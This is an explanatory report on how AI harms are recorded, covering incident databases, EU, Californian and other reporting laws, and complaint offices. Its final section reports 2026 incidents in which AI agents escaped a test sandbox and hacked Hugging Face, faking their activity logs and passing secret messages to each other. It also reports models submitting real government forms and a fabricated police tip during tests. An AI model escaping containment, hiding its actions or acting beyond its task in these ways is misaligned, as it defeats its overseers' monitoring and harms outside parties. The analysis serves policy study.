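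In other cases it is hard to name a victim. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more content about election fraud to the users who were already most sceptical of the result. Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether this directly harmed any users, but the editors included the case because of the possible harm to society. Under the 2026 guide, a similar report might be classed only as an issue if it described a statistical disparity without identifiable events.

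Paeth and colleagues also distinguish facts that outsiders can't see from facts that nobody can recover. A company may have logs it doesn't share, but the logs may also have been destroyed or never kept. The but-for test has a deeper problem, because it depends on what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, and logs can't establish that. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect missing information even where the law requires companies to report.

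One of the classification schemes that researchers have applied to the AI Incident Database (AIID) records uncertainty about technical causes. Annotators label a cause as "known" or "potential", and later editors can revise the label. The labels help anyone who reads the entries closely, but disputed and proven cases still count equally in the headline total.

### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD monitor has no submission form like the AIID's. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing an open submission process, and the monitor relied on news alone.

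It starts with clusters of articles about the same event, which a service called Event Registry tags with AI-related concepts. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, if the models first label an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.

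Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in different outlets. To catch duplicates, the system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether any belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The process runs every day on events from the previous one to four days. It analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD reports the daily output as around ten incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. It does not independently verify the articles. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper based on this data, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which is safer than treating the total as a count of harms.

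### Why the totals differ

In spring 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the AIID's 1,460. With its hazards included, it held about ten times as many entries as the AIID. Their definitions alone don't explain this gap, because the AIID counts near misses as incidents and the OECD does not.

The OECD monitor's four-day window probably explains part of the gap, because later coverage of the same incident can become a new entry. AIID editors add later articles, lawsuits and official investigations to the existing incident. If a chatbot is involved in a death, the family sues six months later, and the company settles the following year, the AIID would have one incident with several reports, while the OECD monitor could have three entries.

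The monitor also accepts many articles that describe a trend or a general danger instead of a single event. The AIID has some entries like this, but its editors try to keep them out. The monitor's models can check a thousand events a day, far more than two editors could, so the monitor probably also picks up real events that the AIID misses.

Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases of chatbots and self-harm shows how much duplicates and trend stories can inflate entry counts. They found 77 matching entries for the United States in 2025 in the OECD monitor. Removing the duplicates and trend stories left three individual cases. The AIID had 12 matching entries for the same year, made up of six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories. The numbers are small, the two searches used different methods, and deaths that lead to lawsuits attract unusually heavy coverage, so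 the ratio of entries to cases can't be applied to the whole OECD monitor.

Some other counts are not independent of these two. The incident tracker on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page charts trends and severity, but it builds on the AIID's data, so a rise in its chart does not corroborate a rise in the AIID's total.

### Other registers, and those that take first-hand accounts

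AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope than the AIID, covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. It also accepts controversies, such as a backlash against a secretive system. But its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form requires links to "high quality, trusted" coverage or research. The form also requires the submitter's real name, though AIAAIC promises to keep reports confidential.

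Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a newer register for failures of AI agents, similarly requires each record to have at least one source that the registry has retrieved. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems, as the CVE list does for ordinary software, so it suits a researcher's finding better than an account of an injury.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "citizen reporting" for reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. But a journalist can write the article that the databases ask for, while most members of the public have to persuade someone else to write it.

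A few organisations take accounts directly from the people affected. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, has a *Harm Report* form that invites people to describe their own experience and makes the answers optional. The group gives the example of a Black man arrested at home after a system wrongly matched his face to security footage, and asks how he could report the harm, know whether algorithmic bias caused it, and prove it.

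The German group AlgorithmWatch opened a form for reporting cases of algorithmic discrimination in May 2025. People can use a pseudonym or leave no contact details, according to its *Report algorithmic discrimination* page. The group says in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) that it investigates the reports itself. That moves much of the burden of proof from the harmed person to an organisation with more time and expertise, although a report with no contact details must be hard to follow up.

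The closest thing to a register run by victims is the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have had delusions or other crises while using chatbots. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, started it in March 2025 while his uncle was in hospital, and found early stories on Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the project's support group had around 200 members, including friends and relatives of those affected. One moderator first contacted the group after a newspaper article mentioned it.

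By March 2026 people had submitted 350 cases to the project, Futurism reported. That equals almost a quarter of the AIID's total, after about a year of work on one kind of harm. The comparison is rough because editors have reviewed the AIID's incidents, while the 350 are submissions, some of which may already be in the AIID. Still, it suggests many people will describe a harm when someone asks them directly. The project also gave researchers chat logs, which show much more of what happened than a typical news article does. It works with lawyers on lawsuits against AI companies too, so some private accounts may become court filings that the AIID can use.

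Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides, proposes a mandatory repository under US federal oversight to collect first-hand reports that officials could investigate. It also suggests an anonymous reporting channel for engineers and whistleblowers. The table compares the current rules.

| Register | Who may submit | Published source required | Scope |
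|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone, including anonymously | Yes | Harms and near misses involving AI; issues listed separately |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, as of September 2025 | Yes, news articles | Actual harms; hazards listed separately |
| AIAAIC | Anyone who gives a real name and email address | Yes | Incidents and controversies |
| Agent Incident Registry | Anyone; public credit can be anonymous | Yes | Failures of AI agents |
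| AlgorithmWatch form | Anyone, including anonymously | No | Algorithmic discrimination |

### The test case

The mother's account would meet most of the AIID's criteria because it describes a specific event, an AI system and a real injury. The cause is open to argument, but the editors ask only whether the seizure would probably have happened anyway. However, nobody has published anything about the case. She could post the screenshots on social media and submit the post, which the editors might accept as a last resort, but that would make her adult child's medical history public. AIAAIC would ask for links to trusted coverage, and the OECD monitor also depends on the news. AlgorithmWatch wants cases of discrimination, and the Human Line Project deals with a different kind of harm. The Algorithmic Justice League would probably take her account. A single article in a Portuguese newspaper would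 give her something to send to the AIID and AIAAIC, even if it added nothing to what she already has on her phone.

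## Laws and complaint offices: who must report, who may, and on what grounds

Reporting laws require companies to report harm themselves, so the reports don't depend on a journalist finding the story. Most of the laws written for AI apply only to the makers of certain systems and cover only serious harm. Other people can usually complain to the authorities that enforce AI laws or to the offices that have long handled consumer and data protection complaints.

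### What the EU calls a serious incident

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment.

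The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own or explain how severe harm must be to count as serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital, threatens their life or temporarily impairs a bodily function. Under the draft, damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price to be serious, and an outage of critical infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct.

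The draft sets a much higher threshold for reporting breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's text covers any breach of the relevant duties, serious or not, but the Commission would count only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender would qualify. The wrongful rejection of one woman probably would not, unless someone showed that the system had treated many others the same way. The Commission wants to spare authorities a stream of reports that need no action. However, discrimination usually comes to light through individual cases, and often only the company that runs the system can see the pattern.

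### How sure a company must be, and how fast it must report

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets the reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the standard is lower, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

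The draft guidance uses a but-for test for the link between an AI system and a harm, as the AI Incident Database does, and it counts indirect causes. If a doctor relies on a system's misreading of a scan and gives the wrong treatment, the harm to the patient is reportable even though the doctor made the final decision.

The draft would also exempt providers from reporting harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users, which could exclude many cases. A provider might argue that a patient who stops a medicine on an AI system's advice has made such an error. The patient's side could answer that the duty extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that people who ask for medical advice can be expected to follow some of it.

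Under Article 73, providers must report most serious incidents within 15 days and deaths within 10. The limit is two days for disruptions of critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", which roughly means serious incidents that also harm people's shared interests in several countries. The limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report first.

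A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a hospital or a bank. Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't reply within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, so they have no duty to report.

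After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. This rule addresses one of the problems with bug bounties, where a company may change its model before anyone outside can reproduce the fault.

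### Which EU duties apply now

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet, because the European Union has postponed three sections of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), a package of amendments that came into force a few days before August 2, sets the new dates. The postponed sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices.

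The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73, but it did postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, there is no category of high-risk providers for Article 73 to bind. The Omnibus doesn't state this consequence, so a court or regulator could read the law differently. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) simply describes obligations for high-risk systems as delayed.

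Even in 2028 the duty will cover only some of the systems in use. Systems that were on the market before the new dates will generally come under the high-risk rules only if their makers significantly change the design. Under the European Union's amendments, a company can also keep selling new units of an old model on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The number of reports may therefore rise for years as companies replace old systems with new ones, even if AI does not become more harmful.

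Some incidents will also go unreported under Article 73 because other laws cover them. Where banks, energy suppliers and similar bodies already report incidents under equivalent EU rules, providers will report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The same applies to medical devices, while cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73 altogether. If an AI system injures a hospital patient, the injury may therefore be reported under medical device law but not under the AI Act. A count of serious AI harm in Europe based only on Article 73 reports will miss such cases.

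The Commission's guidance is still a draft, with no sign of a final version by early December 2026. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025. The Commission released the draft that September and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Providers can use the draft to prepare, but the 5% rule, the limit on rights cases and the exception for user errors could still change.

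### The separate duty for general-purpose models

The companies behind the leading chatbots already have a separate reporting duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2, 2025, providers of these models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

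Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines are in a code of practice that companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists them. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code adds the cybersecurity category to the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. This category includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, even if nobody has been hurt.

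The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to report if they establish that their model caused the harm or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it learns of the harm. The company must then update the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

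The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the people affected, the model and the available evidence. The analysis of root causes can come later. The company must also include any patterns from its own monitoring that seem connected, which may involve near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that whether this will hold in practice is not yet known.

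A signatory may combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. This suits an office that wants to understand a problem and get it fixed, but, as with bounties, the number of reports won't equal the number of injured people.

The code also requires signatories to give users and third parties clear channels for reporting to the company, and to watch the news, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A user's complaint could therefore start the 15-day reporting period by making the company aware of its model's involvement. The user may never find out whether the complaint led to a report, because the code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports. Herbosch (2026) discusses the intrusion by OpenAI's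 models into the AI company Hugging Face in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The public learned that OpenAI had told the AI Office about this intrusion only because someone disclosed it.

### The EU right to complain

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, doesn't require the complainant to be a user or a victim, so a parent, a competitor or a campaign group could complain. This right adds to existing remedies in court and elsewhere.

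The main obstacle is that a complaint must be about a breach of the AI Act. A person can suffer serious harm from a system whose maker followed every rule, and the Act has no general rule against giving wrong answers. Most of the high-risk rules have been postponed, so for now complaints must rely on the parts that already apply. These include the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI and, since December 2, 2026, a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

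It has also been hard to find out where to complain. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists national contact points by country. In an April 2026 copy, only eight of the 27 countries had an entry, and three of those were awaiting a final national decision. A country without an entry may still have had an authority, since the Commission updates the list as countries notify it.

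The Omnibus made this simpler for the best-known chatbots. If the same company built both the chatbot and the model behind it, the AI Office alone now supervises that chatbot's provider, with some exceptions. The AI Office may act on an Article 85 complaint but doesn't have to open an investigation. It must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties. It doesn't have to publish the complaints, so the public record would show the few that lead to a decision but not how many people complained.

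A different rule applies to complaints about a model itself, rather than a chatbot or other system. Article 89 of the Act gives "downstream providers", the businesses that build their own products on someone else's model, the right to complain. They are more likely than a member of the public to know about a technical breach, but they also depend on the company they would be reporting.

### California's four kinds of incident

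California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
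- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or giving expert help with a biological weapon. If a chatbot's medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 different homes over a year, that would probably not qualify, because the deaths did not occur in a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list.

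A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

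The California law refers to incidents that result in or cause injury, and has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood" standard. The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is still unsure whether its model caused an injury might argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident yet. The deception category requires no injury, however, so California can receive reports of some dangerous behaviour that would fall outside the EU's definition.

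Members of the public report through the same mechanism as developers and must supply the same information, including whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, which they will often not know. Under the law, California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. It need not review reports from the public, so the summary may omit many of them. A low number could mean that few grave incidents happened, that developers didn't recognise them, or that the definition excluded most of the harm.

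### New York, China and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A developer that must report the same event in both states will in practice follow New York's deadline, and may know less about the cause when it files.

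China's rules are mostly about content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers such a service to the public must act when it finds illegal content, for example by stopping its generation and retraining the model, and must report it to the authorities. The company must also provide an easy way for the public to complain, publish how long it will take to respond, and tell people the outcome. Users may also complain directly to the authorities. On paper, these rules entitle people who complain to more than most Western rules do. But "illegal content" in China includes political speech that the government forbids, so a count of these reports would mix censorship cases with safety incidents.

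China also has general rules, in force since November 2025, that require network operators to report more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. An AI failure that disrupts a network or exposes data could fall under these rules, but a chatbot's bad advice would not.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. This duty is closer to describing how a company manages risk than to reporting each injury, so it may not produce a figure comparable with Europe's or California's.

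### Employees who report their own company

Employees can often see evidence that a victim can't, such as logs and other complaints about the same fault, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. At frontier developers, SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a customer service worker who reads hundreds of complaints about dangerous advice probably would not, nor would an outside contractor.

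The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules. The employee is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not submissions to a public incident database. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

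Other whistleblower laws are broader. California's general law protects employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. New York's also covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Neither requires a catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about a chatbot's medical advice might do better to rely on these older laws than on the one written for AI.

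In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. The directive generally protects public disclosure only if an earlier report led to no proper action, the danger is imminent, or an official report would be likely to fail. As with Article 85, the tip has to be about a breach of the law.

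### Consumer protection offices

People have also taken complaints about AI to offices that existed long before chatbots. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and takes reports from anyone, including people reporting on someone else's behalf. It asks people to describe what happened but doesn't require proof, and it doesn't resolve individual cases. The reports go into a database called Consumer Sentinel, which law enforcement agencies across the country can search for patterns.

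The FTC publishes yearly totals by type of problem, such as identity theft or online shopping, but not by the technology involved, so a reader can't look up how many reports involved AI. The agency's Consumer Sentinel database took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024. Some of the scams reported must have used cloned voices or AI-written messages, but the victims may not have known.

The best public evidence on AI complaints to the FTC comes from a records request by the magazine Wired. Wired reported in October 2025 that the agency had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between November 2022 and August 2025. Many were about ordinary problems, such as trouble cancelling a subscription. At least seven people alleged that the chatbot had contributed to delusions, paranoia or a similar crisis. One was a mother in Utah, who said ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed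 medication.

These accounts are unverified, and their number is tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users, even though anyone can use the FTC's form and it asks for little evidence. The Human Line Project's 350 cases are also unverified, and the periods and countries differ, but the gap between the two counts suggests that an easy form is of limited use if people don't think of using it to report what happened to them.

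The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) handles complaints about banks, lenders, credit reports and other financial services. It forwards each complaint to the company, which generally has 15 days to respond. Its public database has listed complaints once the company confirms that the person is a customer or the 15 days have passed. The bureau publishes the person's own description only with consent and after removing personal details, and it doesn't verify the allegations.

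The CFPB is unusually open because it publishes individual complaints, and researchers can search the descriptions for words such as "chatbot". In a 2023 report on banks' chatbots, the bureau said it had received numerous complaints from customers who couldn't get straightforward answers from their financial institutions. A keyword search finds complaints about AI that people can see. Someone rejected by a lender's algorithm may know only that they were turned down, and will complain about the lender without mentioning AI.

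State attorneys general also take consumer complaints, mostly through online forms. Their rules differ, but they usually ask for a description of the problem and any supporting documents. Many offices contact the company to try to settle the dispute, and they may investigate if they see a pattern. The offices have no shared national register of these complaints and no common category for AI.

Attorneys general can also ask companies for better reporting. Such a request doesn't create a legal duty, but attorneys general can sue. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity incidents, by publishing procedures and directly notifying affected users.

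Organisations may also complain. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate chatbots that presented themselves as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Such groups can test a product repeatedly and write a legal argument, which an injured user can rarely do alone. But a group's complaint counts as one complaint no matter how many people the product has harmed.

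### Data protection authorities

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people may complain to their national authority if they believe someone's use of their personal data breaks the law. They may also ask a non-profit to act for them, and some countries let such groups complain on their own initiative. The authority must examine the complaint and tell the person about its progress or outcome within three months.

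A GDPR complaint must allege a breach of the law rather than harm, but the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and that can cover what a chatbot invents about someone. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. The accuracy rule would not cover an invented drug dose, because a drug dose is not information about a person.

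Some complaints concern data that people never gave the system. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the British and Irish data protection authorities opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, such as those made with X's Grok tool. The European Commission and Britain's communications regulator did the same. These four investigations into the same broad problem could easily appear as four entries in a list of official actions, while the number of people in the images is unknown.

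National authorities publish selected decisions and annual figures, but there is no combined EU count of complaints about AI. Companies must also notify these authorities of personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours. A leak from an AI company would appear among ordinary data breaches, whether or not an AI system caused it.

### The channels compared

The table leaves out whistleblower rules. "None" in the causal column means that a person doesn't have to show that an AI system caused harm, though most of these offices need some legal ground before they can act.

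| Channel | Obliged reporters | Permitted reporters | Causal standard | Harm threshold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must alert them and the authorities | None | Established link or reasonable likelihood; suspicion for deaths | Death or serious harm; large-scale breaches of rights, in the draft guidance | No public register |
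| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Users and third parties, to the company | Established link or reasonable suspicion | Death, serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | No duty to publish reports |
| AI Act, Article 85 | None | Any person or organisation | None | None, but needs a suspected breach of the Act | AI Office decisions, not complaints |
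| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Any member of the public | Must result in or cause the injury; no injury needed for deception | Four narrow kinds of incident | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| FTC | None | Anyone | None | None | Totals by category |
| CFPB | None | Consumers and people acting for them | None | None, but must involve a financial product or service | Individual complaints, without personal details |
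| State attorneys general | None | Mostly consumers; varies by state | None | None | Varies by state |
| EU data protection authorities | Organisations that suffer a data breach | The person concerned, or a group acting for them | None | None, but needs a suspected breach of data protection law | Selected decisions and annual figures |

The channels that oblige companies to report have high thresholds for harm, while those open to everyone have low ones. A high threshold for mandatory reports makes sense because a company could not send the AI Office every complaint it gets, but it leaves out harms that are serious for one person and unremarkable to a regulator. The code of practice comes closest to covering these harms, because it includes serious harm to a single person's health and lets that person alert the company.

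### The test case

If the seizure put the 19-year-old in hospital, it would probably count as serious harm under the EU's draft guidance. Article 73 would not help, because it doesn't yet seem to bind anyone and a general-purpose chatbot may not be high-risk. The mother's best chance of an official report is to send her screenshots to the company. If it has signed the code of practice and its model is classed as having systemic risk, it would have 15 days to tell the AI Office once it reasonably suspected that the model had caused the harm. But the company would make that judgement, and she might never learn what it decided. She could complain under Article 85 even though she was not the user, but she would have to name a breach of the AI Act, and the Commission's list had no contact point for Portugal in April 2026. California would let her file a report, but bad advice to one patient is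 not among its four kinds of incident. The FTC would take her account without proof, as it did with the mother in Utah, but would be unlikely to act on her case alone. Only her child, or a group acting for the child, could complain to Portugal's data protection authority, and the bad advice is not a data protection matter. But under the GDPR the child can ask the company for a copy of their personal data, which should include the conversation. The company normally has a month to reply, and a full transcript would be much stronger evidence than the screenshots.

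## Incidents of 2026 that tested the reporting rules

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had reached real computer systems and websites outside the test. The two cases that drew the most official attention differ greatly in severity. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, while an Anthropic model sent incomplete visa applications to the US government. Probably no law required a report of either case.

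### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems and shut the attack down. It announced the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

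To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off their usual safeguards and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

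KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the victim noticed and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But OpenAI had earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

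### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Because the breach caused no injury or catastrophe, it could have qualified only as the kind in which a model deceives its developer.

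Arnold and Llerena break this category into three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents may have done so, or they may just have used every means available to solve the task. In July the public accounts didn't show whether they had hidden their actions. Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills on set tasks and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Third, the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited financial damage and did not come close to causing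 mass casualties.

METR and Redwood Research published some of the missing evidence in late August. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, although the third condition is still in doubt. The findings came too late to help anyone apply the rule on time. OpenAI knew of the incident by July 21 at the latest, so any report was due by August 5 under the 15-day limit.

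Arnold and Llerena object that the law has the order backwards, because a company or an official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event points to greater danger, without the kind of information a report is supposed to produce. SB 53 requires very little in the report itself, but a developer must settle difficult questions before it knows whether it has to file one.

The same problem may recur in New York and Illinois, whose similar laws take effect at the start of 2027 with essentially the same definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

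State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and OpenAI had opposed it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 to cover conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That definition would probably include the breach, but it would not include a model that fills in a public form.

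### Whether the EU required one

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, most likely because it has signed the code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The company may also have wanted to be careful with a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act itself required the notice. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the four outcomes that make an incident serious under the Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required the notice. Herbosch concludes that the breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

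A second doubt is whether the reporting duty covers the models involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), this could exempt a company from the reporting duty for a model it is still testing. That argument could apply to one of the models behind the breach, which was unreleased, but not to the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the European market.

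Companies often test their most capable models with the safeguards off, so a reporting rule that applies only from release misses a period when serious accidents are quite likely.

OpenAI's later conduct shows how much reporting depends on a company's own reading of the rules. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI broke the rule once if both events were serious incidents, or filed one report that wasn't required if neither was. In either case, a count of formal reports would include the first event and omit RubyGems.

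### Twenty visa applications

In the Anthropic case, a model was given an exercise that involved filling out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. A State Department official told Axios that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised the department's systems.

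Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The next day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which grouped the visa case with several others. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

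In another case, on July 18, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a form on the Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found this only in late September, when it rechecked its test results, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic probably found the visa applications in the same review, since it discovered them at about the same time.

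The police received the tip in July, but they marked it as spam and had no way of knowing that an AI wrote it. In terms of the six filters, they could detect that something was wrong but could not attribute it to an AI system. Only Anthropic had the logs that connected the form to a test. The incident would have stayed hidden if the company had not both searched and disclosed what it found.

Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the visa applications. They injured nobody, and none of the public accounts describes the model deceiving Anthropic, so they don't meet SB 53's reporting criteria. They also caused none of the serious harms listed in the EU's AI Act. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. The White House had signed an accord with leading AI companies on September 29, but the accord's commitments were voluntary.

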